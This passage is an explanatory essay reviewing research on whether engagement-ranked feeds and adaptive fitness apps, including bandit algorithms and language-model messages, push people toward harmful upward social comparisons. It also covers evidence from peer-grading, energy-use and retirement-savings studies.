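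If a user of average fitness saw posts at random, half would come from fitter people. If the user saw only the top tenth of posts, about 71% would. The share would rise from 84% to 94% for a user one standard deviation below average, and roughly double, from 16% to 31%, for a user one standard deviation above. Feeds can be more selective than this. JOPR describes X's system as gathering a few thousand candidate posts and showing 35, which is closer to the top 1%. At that cut-off, the average poster in the example would be 0.80 standard deviations above mean fitness.

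The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. It might be near zero if people engage mostly with friends' everyday news, or negative if they linger over other people's disasters, in which case the same calculation would produce a feed of downward comparisons. It could also differ by trait, so that a feed favours better-looking people but not fitter ones. A theory from Brady and colleagues predicts a positive correlation. They argue that people evolved to learn from those with prestige, and that ranking by engagement exploits this along with people's attraction to moral and emotional content. To test whether this applies to social comparison, a researcher would need to rate the standing of the people in a user's feed and in a feed ranked some other way. The best audits of feeds so far have measured politics and emotion instead.

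### When staying longer isn't a sign of value

Companies have a legitimate reason to use engagement. If people spend time on what they value, time spent is a free and plentiful measure of value. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that it can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

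Their model divides the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. The impulsive side reacts to the current post, and if the post hooks it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all, weighing up the whole visit in advance, including the part the impulsive side will control.

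Four quantities describe the situation. Let *v* be the average value of a post to the reflective side while it is still interested, and *W* the value of whatever else she could do in the time a post takes. After each post there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more, and a probability *p* that the impulsive side is hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The visit has one stretch that she wants, averaging 1/(1 − *q*) posts, and then possibly another that she doesn't, averaging *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, during which she gains nothing and loses *W* each time. So, for as long as she uses the app,

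posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value is below zero, she doesn't visit. Setting *v* at 3, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.5 gives these results:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tried increasingly moreish posts would see a user's visits triple in length, with no sign that they were becoming worthless to her until she abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the posts that maximise engagement leave the user with a net value of exactly zero.

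In this model, engagement isn't always a bad measure. Maximising it comes close to maximising value when no post is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable. Some posts are also both moreish and good. When the most engaging posts aren't the most valuable, they may be more moreish, or they may hold the interest of the user's reflective side for longer while giving it less each time, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video.

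Upward comparisons could fit any of these descriptions. The walker may stare at the runner's medal and regret it, or she may read a faster walker's training plan and be glad she did. Upward comparisons also tend to raise motivation and lower mood, so many might spoil her evening but get her out walking the next morning. It's unclear how to score these, and on reflection she might think the walk was worth the bad evening.

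The model may be too optimistic in assuming that users can judge accurately, before opening the app, how much a visit will be worth. Gerber and colleagues have suggested that people compare upward because they expect to find that they are nearly as good as the other person. If so, users will overestimate the value of a visit, and could keep coming back to an app that leaves them worse off than staying away.

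### Asking users what they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what users want, then users should report being disappointed by a feed ranked by engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in a random order, saying how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

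Participants rated the tweets that Twitter had picked slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be rated higher than a randomly chosen recent one only about 52% of the time. But participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but it brought almost no extra satisfaction overall, and less satisfaction with political tweets.

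Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious. But it also cut out tweets from the reader's political opponents while keeping tweets hostile to those opponents. The simulation is a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it had only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them.

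A newer study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests something similar. The researchers measured volunteers' values, then monitored which posts they engaged with. The volunteers were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with posts they found agreeable. "They are saying, in effect, engagement equals values, but it's not that simple," Epstein told Stanford HAI, the university institute that helped to fund the work.

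Neither study measured whether users compared themselves with the people they saw. A ranking may amplify anger at an opponent's post without amplifying envy of a friend's holiday, or the reverse. Asking people what they want may not prevent harmful comparisons either, because people tend to choose upward targets even without a feed. If the walker would tick "yes, show me more like this" under the marathon medal, a feed ranked by her stated preferences would keep showing her medals. She might answer differently if asked how she felt afterwards.

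### Would discouraged users leave?

The opposing argument is that companies want to keep users for years, and a user whom the app makes miserable will eventually stop opening it. A company that measures retention (whether people keep coming back) should therefore find that harmful comparisons cost it money. It would then show fewer of them, even if it never measured anyone's mood.

Cunningham and colleagues report evidence of a similar pattern with low-quality posts, which increased use at first but reduced it over time. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was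 down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

The same reversal could happen with comparisons, and whether a company noticed would depend on how long it waited. In an extension of the earlier invented example, users who see mixed targets spend 10 minutes a day on the app, and 1% of those remaining quit each day. Users who see upward targets spend 12 minutes a day, but 1.5% quit each day. Over two weeks, the average person who starts with upward targets logs 153 minutes, against 131 for mixed targets. Over her whole time with the app, however, she logs 800 minutes, against 1,000 for mixed targets. After about day 36, the upward group logs fewer minutes each day than the mixed group because more of its users have quit, but its running total stays ahead until about day 90.

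According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a feature by running experiments that last one or two weeks. In this example, a two-week test would favour upward targets. Many companies also keep some users on an older version for six to twelve months to check the cumulative effect of their changes. A check of that length would reveal the problem, provided the company counted the people who had left, because the average among those still using the app would stay at 12 minutes throughout.

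Even a patient company would have trouble optimising for long-run retention. Cunningham and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to find the ranking weights that maximise it. Testing each set of weights requires a large, long experiment, and data from ordinary use can mislead because people who see different posts also differ in other ways.

More basically, comparisons may hurt people without driving them away. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline knows that the link let her down, but a walker who feels slow after seeing a runner's medal may blame herself rather than the app. The diary studies found that people tend to compare themselves more after feeling low, and Meyer and colleagues' students were no less willing to do another round after discouraging feedback. People also stay on a platform because their friends, club or customers are there, so the company can make them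 somewhat unhappy without losing them.

Retention also sets only a minimum standard. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user at a moreishness of 0.8 stays even though her visits are worth no more to her than what she would otherwise be doing. A company could keep her at that level indefinitely. Users also differ in what else they could be doing. With the same *v* and *q* as before, someone whose alternatives are worth 1.3 per post would have quit by a moreishness of 0.75, while someone with an empty evening, whose alternatives are worth 0.5, would stay even at 0.9. People with the best alternatives leave first, so departures are a weak warning about the people with the fewest alternatives.

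Milli and colleagues tested one prediction of the retention argument. They reasoned that since platforms choose ranking algorithms partly for retention, and pleasant feelings bring people back, readers should feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious after the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09). The prediction was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed. Perhaps the pressure for retention selects posts that make people feel something, pleasant or not. But the study recorded reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it can't show whether the sadder readers later stopped using Twitter.

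### What would settle it?

Under both arguments, upward comparisons can lengthen visits and users may eventually leave, so neither long sessions nor departures alone can show which is right. The arguments differ on what happens in between. If engagement and retention are both poor guides to wellbeing, users who see more upward comparisons will feel worse for months and still come back at the usual rate. If optimising for retention discourages harmful comparisons, users should start missing days and closing accounts soon after their mood falls, while the harm is still modest.

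A platform could separate these possibilities by randomly varying the share of upward targets in people's feeds, changing nothing else, and following everyone for six months to a year. It would record time spent and return visits and ask about mood at regular intervals, including among people who had quit. Otherwise, a feed that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to have improved mood. If mood and return visits both fell, a company could largely avoid the harm by optimising for long-run retention. If mood fell but return visits held steady, it would need to measure mood itself. If mood didn't change, the share of upward targets would matter much less than the laboratory experiments suggest.

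Detecting how a ranking change affects wellbeing takes a large experiment, because even large changes typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a change that favoured "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the change and a group that had gone six months without it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings for six months. Use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, and people reported more negative experiences on social media, but their wellbeing didn't detectably change. These results make it unlikely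 that ordinary ranking changes have large average effects on wellbeing, but they are only weak evidence about the effects of comparison, because neither experiment was designed to change whom users compared themselves with.

A smaller company could start with cheaper checks that Kleinberg and colleagues propose for posts in general. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could also suggest a break partway through the feed, which would interrupt impulsive scrolling and give users a chance to reflect and leave. If many people quit at that point, the preceding posts were probably keeping them there against their better judgement. An app could place these breaks at random after upward, mixed and downward comparison targets, and compare how often people quit after each type.

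## Does it help when an algorithm picks the comparison target?

Companies could reward their software for something the user wants, such as more exercise, rather than for minutes of use, and let it find the comparison targets that bring this about. Researchers have tried this in fitness apps, but only recently and on a small scale. In their 2020 review of research on such apps, *Social Comparison Features in Physical Activity Promotion Apps*, Arigo, Brown, Pasko and Suls found that tailored goals and feedback were common but saw no mention of tailored comparisons.

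### A trial with 48 walkers

Zhu and colleagues' walking app was one of the first attempts to have an algorithm pick the comparison target. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 22, at an American university and asked them to complete 21 daily sessions within four weeks. In the first nine sessions, everyone saw the upward, mixed and downward sets three times each. A bandit algorithm then chose the sets for one group, while the control group kept seeing random sets. They excluded five people who had completed fewer than 14 sessions, which left 23 in the bandit group and 25 in the control group.

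The bandit did not clearly get people to walk more. The control group's average fell from 6,617 steps a day in the first nine sessions to 5,869 afterwards, while the bandit group's barely changed, from 5,978 to 5,913. The smaller drop is weak evidence of a benefit, because the bandit group started about 640 steps lower and the two groups finished almost level. The difference was not statistically significant. But the average for each set of profiles had a standard error of roughly 500 to 800 steps, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of a few hundred steps a day.

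After people viewed a profile, their motivation rating on the five-point scale rose by an average of 0.146 points in the bandit group and 0.019 points in the control group (*p* = 0.004). The difference was no longer significant when Zhu and colleagues adjusted for gender, race and age (*p* = 0.17).

In that second analysis, the gap between the groups grew from 0.13 points to 0.16, but the standard error of each group's average rose from between 0.02 and 0.04 to more than 0.1. The first test probably counted every session as separate evidence, while the second allowed for the similarity among one person's ratings, which makes them less informative about people in general than the same number of ratings from different students. It is therefore unclear whether the bandit raised motivation. The trial also did not measure mood, so it can't show whether any gain in motivation came with a drop in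 mood.

The results for each set raise a further doubt about what the bandit had learned.

| Set shown in the last 12 sessions | Control: days with step data | Control: change in motivation | Bandit: days with step data | Bandit: change in motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 91 | +0.01 | 100 | +0.10 |
| Mixed | 79 | −0.12 | 13 | +0.31 |
| Upward | 98 | −0.11 | 109 | +0.04 |

The bandit almost stopped showing mixed sets, although motivation rose most after them. That rise may be chance, as it comes from only 13 days. The bandit's reward also counted steps as much as motivation, and people seem to have walked less on mixed days. *Selection of and Response to Physical Activity–Based Social Comparisons*, a series of three studies led by Danielle Arigo, appears to include the first nine days of the same trial. The number of people, average age and split between men and women match.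 Those participants took about 540 fewer steps on days with a mixed set than on other days (*p* = 0.05).

The mixed set nearly disappeared, which Zhu and colleagues read as a sign that the bandit had sorted people into upward and downward comparers. The bandit could equally have responded to a dip that most of the group shared, then split people between the other two sets largely by chance. When it took over, it had only three days of data on each set for each person. If someone's steps typically vary by 3,000 from day to day, the difference between two three-day averages will typically be off by about 2,450 steps. Seeing a stranger's profile is unlikely to change anyone's step count by nearly that much.

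Zhu and colleagues also compared the bandit's choices with a questionnaire in which, before the trial, participants had rated their tendencies to compare themselves upward and downward. The researchers expected the choices to agree increasingly with these answers, but the correlation turned negative. People who described themselves as upward comparers tended to get downward targets.

An inaccurate questionnaire may explain this result. In the control group, people's answers barely correlated (−0.06) with which walker they opened on days when they could compare in either direction. It's also possible that people walk more after seeing targets they like less, in which case the bandit was working as designed, because its reward included steps and motivation but not whether people liked the targets. With so few days of data per person, the result could also be due to chance.

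### When the software changes the person it is modelling

Zhu and colleagues drew a more general lesson from the trial, which they call the personalization paradox. Software models a user and changes what she sees to suit the model. This affects her later behaviour, which is then no longer a clean test of whether the model was right.

An algorithm that picks comparison targets can create a self-reinforcing loop, in which it narrows a user's options and her choices then seem to confirm its view of her. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in which walkers people opened came from stable differences between people, rather than changes in the same person from day to day. The figure was zero in both groups during the first nine sessions. Afterwards it was 36% in the bandit group and 9% in the control group (*p* = 0.02). This doesn't necessarily mean that the bandit helped people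 settle into their real preferences, because it may have narrowed the options they chose from.

That doesn't follow, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that users have no preferences and open one of the four profiles at random. Half of them see the upward set on five days out of six and the downward set on the sixth, and the other half see the reverse. If we score each choice by how far the walker is ahead of or behind the user, stable differences between people account for 37% of the variation. This apparent consistency comes entirely from the sets users were shown. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing may explain part of their result.

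The bandit in this trial did not learn from which profile people opened, so the loop could not distort its choices, although it could still mislead the researchers. In a feed that learns from clicks, the loop could distort the system's choices too. Zhu and colleagues suggest requiring the system to offer a mixed set periodically, so that users can show a different preference. They had included the mixed set partly for this purpose, but no rule required the bandit to use it, and it did so on only 13 of 222 days.

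The paradox can also arise because the user changes in response to what the system shows her, even though its description of her may have been correct at first. Zhu and colleagues imagine a viewer who likes science fiction, gets little else from her film service and starts wanting documentaries. The problem is worse for an exercise app, which is meant to change its users. If it gets someone from 6,000 steps to 9,000, the comparisons that got her there may no longer suit her, and psychologists don't know whether people compare upward more as they become more active.

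A bandit algorithm that keeps a plain running average is slow to pick up such changes. The twentieth time it tries an option, the new result moves the estimate only a twentieth of the way toward that result. Engineers can give recent days more weight, but then a single unusual day has more influence.

Zhu and colleagues kept their app neutral by leaving out rankings and step goals, but they suspect this also made it less motivating. They raise the option of keeping an app neutral until it has learned a user's preferences, and only then turning on the competitive features. But someone who enjoys looking at faster walkers in a list without rankings may feel differently when the app ranks her below them.

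### Comparing oneself with people who don't exist

Participants seem to have believed that the profiles belonged to real people, and the researchers tried to hide what they were studying, for example by giving participants an unrelated personality test. Psychologists often do this because people who know that a study is about comparison may compare themselves differently. *Selection of and Response to Physical Activity–Based Social Comparisons* reports that participants gave informed consent and that a university review board approved the procedures. But a person who agrees to use a walking app for a study has not knowingly agreed to let software invent people to influence her.

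If people compare themselves with others to find out where they stand, as Festinger thought, made-up profiles also misinform them. The app set each profile's steps as a percentage of the user's own, so the profiles didn't show how far other people walk. Someone with 6,000 steps might see an upward set that topped out at 8,400. If she walked 8,400 the next day, the upward set would then run from 9,240 to 11,760. She could have caught up with a real walker, but the profiles in the upward set would always stay ahead of her.

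This probably did little damage to healthy students over a few weeks. A commercial app might do the same for years to people who never agreed to be in an experiment, without a review board's oversight. Zhu and colleagues planned to try real users' profiles next. Using real profiles would be more honest, but the software could then choose only from actual users, and someone near the bottom might have nobody lower to compare themselves with.

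### Asking users, or letting them choose

A system can ask users for their preference instead of inferring it, as Mollee and Klein did with an online exercise programme in *The Effectiveness of Upward and Downward Social Comparison of Physical Activity* (2016). Later researchers describe the result differently. Zhu and colleagues report that targets matched to people's stated preferences worked better than generic ones, whereas Arigo's group writes that preferred targets seemed to work better than non-preferred ones. Under the second description, preferred targets might still work no better than a random mixture.

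Klein, Manzoor and Mollee built the same idea into Active2Gether, the fitness system that asked new users which direction of comparison they preferred. *Active2Gether* (2017) describes how the app ranked each user in a list of others by steps over the past seven days and updated the ranking at every visit. The app tried to fill the list with the user's Facebook friends rather than invented peers, and it showed the group's average beside the user's own activity. Middelweerd, Mollee and colleagues (2020) recruited 104 young adults to evaluate the app in *The Use and Effects of an App-Based Physical Activity Intervention “Active2Gether”*. Because the app combined coaching with several kinds of comparison, an evaluation of the whole app can't show how much the choice of targets contributed.

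Asking people is less useful if their answers don't predict what they look at, as in Zhu and colleagues' control group. Letting people choose afresh each day, as in the daily studies led by Arigo, avoids that problem. In the 53-person study, participants opened the profile of someone ahead of them 54% of the time. They most often opened the closest walker, at 90% of their own steps, when all four were behind them, the furthest, at 140%, when all four were ahead, and the one at 120% when the set was mixed.

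On both days, the user opened the profile of the walker with the most steps on the screen. A system that recorded only the gap between her step count and that walker's might conclude that she liked people slightly behind her on Monday and far ahead of her on Tuesday. She may have been choosing the highest step count both times.

The walkers people chose to compare themselves with didn't reliably motivate them. Motivation rose by 0.10 points on an average day, but it fell slightly on days when people chose someone whose step count was 60% or 110% of their own. The fall at 110% was only 0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though many psychologists would expect a target just ahead to be the most encouraging.

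People walked about 725 more steps on days when they opened the most distant targets, at 60% and 140%, than on days when they opened closer ones (*p* = 0.05). Looking at someone far behind therefore went with slightly lower motivation but more walking. If that pattern is real, a reward that combines motivation and steps, as Zhu and colleagues' does, adds together two measures that moved in opposite directions. These are also correlations, and someone who already plans a long walk may be more inclined to open an impressive profile.

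In another study in the series, each of 54 students shared a team leaderboard with another real participant and one invented player. The real partners made the gaps in step counts much wider, and people sometimes opened the profile of someone with more than twenty times their own steps. Neither motivation nor steps differed detectably between days when people looked at someone with more steps and days when they looked at someone with fewer.

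The finer breakdown shows how easily small samples mislead. Participants averaged about 5,500 steps on days when they chose someone at 180% of their own total, but about 1,900 when they chose someone at 190%, based on five and six choices respectively. No plausible theory of comparison predicts such a sharp drop, but a bandit algorithm that treated the two distances as separate arms would start by acting on it.

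The studies may have missed some bad reactions because of dropout. Of the 119 students who expressed interest in the 53-person study, 66 did not complete the required days. In the team study, 35 out of 90 did not. Some may never have started, but the results would also exclude anyone who quit early because the profiles put them off.

*Development and Initial Testing of a Personalized, Adaptive, and Socially Focused Web Tool* (Arigo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for women aged 40 to 60 at raised risk of heart disease, who have more to gain from exercise than students who already care about it. Each morning the user asks to see a highly active, moderately active or not-so-active peer, or states no preference and gets one at random. The peer is fictitious, but her picture matches the user's age and ethnic background, and her profile describes her family, her work and her biggest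 obstacle to exercise. A highly active peer is shown with 130% of the user's activity from the day before, a moderately active peer with roughly 100% and a not-so-active peer with 68%. The designers call the tool adaptive because the peer's activity is based on the user's own, but the tool doesn't learn which peers help her.

Arigo, Bercovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and adaptive physical activity-based social comparison opportunities for women*, tested adaptive profiles with 88 women (average age 52). The women viewed profiles once a day for a week while wearing activity monitors. Their responses to more active peers fitted Buunk and Ybema's identification-contrast model. Responses to less active peers were harder to interpret, and in interviews the women described benefits of feeling a bond with the peer. A woman's responses could also vary from day to day, which suggests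 that a preference recorded at sign-up would soon go out of date.

All 88 women in the study saw personalised profiles, so it can't show whether these helped more than random profiles would have. The abstract reports no results for mood or harm.

### When two players share one target

Team games add a difficulty, because one decision by the software changes the comparison for several people at once. *Improving Fairness in Adaptive Social Exergames via Shapley Bandits* (Gray, Villareale and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of this using a phone game called Step Heroes. Players fight enemies in teams of three, and a blossom above each character grows with that player's steps. Two of the players are real and don't know that the third is artificial. A bandit algorithm decides how many steps the artificial player appears to have taken.

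Suppose, with invented numbers, that an artificial teammate with a high step count leads one player to walk 900 more steps a day but discourages the other, who walks 300 fewer. A teammate whose step count falls between the two players' would lead each to walk 250 more. The first teammate adds 600 steps to the team's daily total and the second adds 500, so a bandit algorithm that maximises the total will choose the first every day. Over three weeks, the discouraged player walks 6,300 fewer steps, but the software counts the result as a success. Gray and colleagues call this the greedy bandit problem.

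They looked for signs of it in an earlier trial with the same kind of team. They ranked each player by how many steps she took and by how often the bandit chose the option it estimated to be best for her. Players who ranked higher on the first measure than on the second tended to miss more sessions, as one would expect if neglect drives people away. But the correlation was only 0.16, and with about 50 people, chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

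Their remedy draws on the Shapley value, a formula from economics for dividing the credit for a joint result. One imagines the team assembling in every possible order, notes how much each player adds to the total when she joins, and takes the average. In principle this credits a player for getting her teammates to walk more. The researchers could not observe how each team would have done without a given player, however, so they estimated it by adding up the remaining players' steps. With that shortcut, a player's Shapley value is just her own step count. The system then tracks, for each player,

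disparity = | her share of the human players' steps − her share of the days on which the bandit chose what suited her best |

and favours whichever player will bring the sum of the disparities down furthest.

In an example from Gray and colleagues, one player has taken 27,500 steps after nine days and had her best option on five of them, while the other has taken 32,800 steps and had hers on four. The first player has a 0.456 share of the steps and 0.556 of the favourable days, and the second has 0.544 and 0.444, so the disparity between shares is 0.1 for each. Favouring the first player again would raise the sum of the two disparities from 0.2 to 0.288, while favouring the second would cut it to 0.088, so the bandit picks the option that suits the second player.

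This is fairness in proportion to contribution. Someone who takes a fifth of the steps is due a favourable comparison on a fifth of the days, even if she walks little because she is ill or discouraged. For the sake of wellbeing, people who walk less might need favourable comparisons more often. Gray and colleagues recognise that a player also contributes just by taking part, which their measure leaves out.

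Simulations in *Distribution Fairness in Multiplayer AI Using Shapley Constraints* (Gray, Zhu and Ontañón, 2023) suggested that the method would work as intended, treating virtual players more evenly with a slight loss in performance. The 21-day trial of Step Heroes, with 46 people, was less conclusive.

| How the software set the artificial player's steps | People | Change in daily steps from baseline | Motivation after a session |
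|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | −69 | 1.32 |
| Bandit maximising steps and motivation | 14 | +171 | 1.40 |
| Shapley bandit | 18 | −313 | 1.45 |

None of the differences in steps was statistically significant. Motivation was higher with the Shapley bandit than with random choice (*p* = 0.011), but it didn't differ detectably between the two bandits. Players missed 25% of sessions with the Shapley bandit and 26% with the ordinary one.

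Gray and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method retains players better. They rely on the correlation between disparity and missed sessions, which was 0.16 with the ordinary bandit and −0.39 with the Shapley bandit, and report that the two differ significantly (*p* < 0.05). But the usual test for comparing correlations, applied to groups of 14 and 18 people, gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. The negative correlation is also odd evidence of success, because it means that players who were treated more favourably than their steps had earned tended to miss more sessions.

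Of the participants with the ordinary bandit, 69% probably noticed no effect on their motivation. The paper's text reports that they described a negative effect, but the researchers' coding scheme has categories only for an effect, no effect and an occasional effect.

The trial did not measure mood, but a few participants mentioned it in their comments. One who had been ill was relieved to see others with equally few steps, and another admitted to opening the profiles of people further behind to feel better. Someone whose teammates were always behind found it a little frustrating.

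### Letting a language model write the comparison

Language models now let software write a new message for each user as well as pick one from a list. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tried both in a 30-day trial. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively. Each day they received one message that encouraged them to track their own activity, stressed the benefits of exercise, stressed the downsides of inactivity, or compared them with other people. The software was therefore choosing whether to prompt a social comparison at all, rather than whether to compare the user with people doing better or worse.

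The researchers randomly chose how each person's message would be produced each day, then asked the person to rate how acceptable it was from 1 to 5.

| Who chose the kind of message | Who wrote it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Fixed template | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model that received the last ten days' history | Language model | 3.89 |
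| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

Having a language model write the message raised the rating by about a point, but letting a bandit algorithm choose the kind of message made little or no difference. Among the template messages, those the bandit picked scored slightly higher than the random ones in the raw averages, but slightly lower after adjustment for the kind of message and the user's state. The gain from the language model may not all come from personalisation. Song and colleagues point out that the templates were much shorter than the generated messages, and people may have preferred longer ones.

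Comparison messages received an average rating of 3.13, against 3.74 for messages about the benefits of exercise and 2.93 for those about the costs of inactivity. The bandit used these ratings as its reward, so it could learn to send fewer comparisons to people who disliked them. A reward based on ratings is gentler than one based on minutes of use. But a user may like a message that doesn't help her, and the trial did not test whether anyone walked more. HeartSteps, an earlier trial that Song and colleagues cite, found that well-timed prompts increased people's steps, but the effect faded over time.

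Unlike Zhu's and Gray's trials, this one recorded mood, which participants rated from 1 to 100 each day before their message arrived. Song and colleagues used the mood ratings only to adjust their analysis, and found that people in a better mood rated messages slightly more favourably, by about 0.06 points for every 10 points of mood. They did not test whether mood was lower the day after a comparison message than the day after another kind of message. The daily ratings would allow at least a rough test, especially for days when the message was chosen at random.

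The trial also wasn't designed to measure harm. Its closest measure was a questionnaire about people's reasons for exercising, which only 28 people completed both before and after the trial. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement that they felt guilty when they didn't exercise fell by 0.68, and their agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose by 0.46. Neither change was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of items tested, and the final survey took place during an exam period. Everyone had also received a mixture of messages, so even a clear change could not have been attributed to the comparisons.

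## Whom does relative feedback motivate, and whom does it discourage?

Relative feedback tells people how their performance compares with that of others. Researchers have tested it in online courses, gyms, workplaces and hundreds of thousands of homes, with far more participants than the fitness-app trials had. Nearly all of these experiments used a rule set in advance, such as comparing each household with its neighbours, and didn't adjust it to anyone's response. They can therefore show how people at different starting points react to the same kind of comparison, which an adaptive system would need to learn, but not whether the system would learn it or what happens to someone who keeps getting a comparison because an algorithm has learned that she responds to it.

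### Excellent work that looks typical

Students in large online courses often mark randomly assigned essays by their classmates. For *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, Rogers and Feller (2016) followed 5,740 students who had submitted a course's only essay and marked at least three essays by others. They measured the quality of the essays each student marked by the scores other people gave those essays. They then checked who earned a certificate, which required a final grade of 85 regardless of how other students did.

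About 68% of the students who read average essays earned a certificate, compared with only 45% of the 100 students who happened to read the best essays. Among the fifth of students who read the best essays, 64% earned a certificate, against 68% of everyone else. That gap amounts to about 46 lost certificates, and those 100 students account for roughly half of them. Reading poor essays brought no matching benefit.

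Rogers and Feller predicted a straight-line relationship but found only a slight one, of about one percentage point for each standard deviation of essay quality. They found the steep fall at the top only when they looked more closely. The statistical evidence for it is good (*p* = 0.007), but a figure based on 100 people could easily be off by ten points. The study may also have missed some of the harm, because it left out anyone who gave up before marking three essays.

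In a second experiment, 361 online workers each wrote a short essay and then marked two others, which were either both excellent or both poor. Afterwards, 27% of those who had read excellent essays chose to write another, compared with 43% of those who had read poor ones. Readers of excellent essays felt less able to match what they had read, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in quitting. They also cared less about being good at such essays, but that didn't explain who quit. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because excellent essays discouraged people rather than because poor ones encouraged them.

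Rogers and Feller tested whether weak writers suffered most, as one would expect. They found no sign of this in either study, but they could have detected only a very large difference. But in a training course for community health workers, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee found that just expecting to learn their rank made low-ability trainees perform worse.

Rogers and Feller think that the students mistook exceptional essays for typical ones. They argue that an employee of the year award does less damage because everyone knows the winner is unusual. They use the same idea to explain an awkward earlier finding, that students who habitually compare themselves with better students tend to do well. These students seek out excellent work and probably know that it is excellent. If this is right, a course platform that showed the highest-rated essays as examples, without indicating how rare they were,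 would put every student in the same position as those 100.

### Drifting towards the average

Relative feedback can also change the behaviour of people who are already doing well. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung notes on the doors. Each note gave the household's daily use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. The researchers also drew a face on half of the notes, smiling for households below the average and frowning for those above it.

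| Starting use | Message | Change in the first week (kWh a day) | Change over the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Comparison only | +0.89 | +0.98 |
| Below average | Comparison and smile | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Above average | Comparison only | −1.22 | −1.03 |
| Above average | Comparison and frown | −1.72 | −1.23 |

Low users who got only the comparison began using about 9% more electricity. They had learned that they used less than their neighbours, and they made less effort to save, much like the people in Diel's diaries who tried less hard after comparing themselves with someone worse off. This doesn't show that the households were discouraged, because nobody asked them how they felt, and they may have enjoyed using more air conditioning.

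The experiment is also weaker than its fame suggests, because every household received a comparison. Households that happen to use little electricity in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, and those that use unusually large amounts tend to use less, whether or not they receive a comparison. The fairest test therefore compares the two groups of low users. Judging by the published statistics, the gap between them could easily be chance in the first week (*p* ≈ 0.15) and is only just significant over the following three (*p* ≈ 0.04).

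Looking back at the study, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe how it led to the start-up Opower, which sends people reports that compare their energy use with that of similar homes nearby and express approval of low use. Later studies differ on whether low users still increase their use. Byrne and colleagues found that some low users did, as did households that had overestimated their own use relative to others. An earlier version of Knittel and Stolper's *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (2020) reported suggestive signs of such increases, with effects ranging from a cut of 30 kWh a month to a rise of 10. In the published version, the predictions range from a cut of 1 kWh to a cut of 33, with almost no increases.

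### A savings letter that backfired

People who learn that they are behind their peers can respond by falling further behind. For *The Effect of Providing Peer Information on Retirement Savings Decisions* (2015), Beshears, Choi and colleagues worked with an American manufacturer that was writing to employees who saved little or nothing in its pension plan. Each letter included a simple form for starting to save 6% of pay, or for raising contributions to that level. In a random subset of letters, the researchers added the share of colleagues of about the same age who were already saving.

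The information about colleagues reduced sign-ups most among unionised workers who had never joined the plan and whom the company did not enrol automatically. Within a month, 6.3% of those who received it signed up, compared with 9.9% of those who did not. The researchers had expected it to increase sign-ups most in this group, because many of its members had probably stayed out of the plan through inertia rather than conviction.

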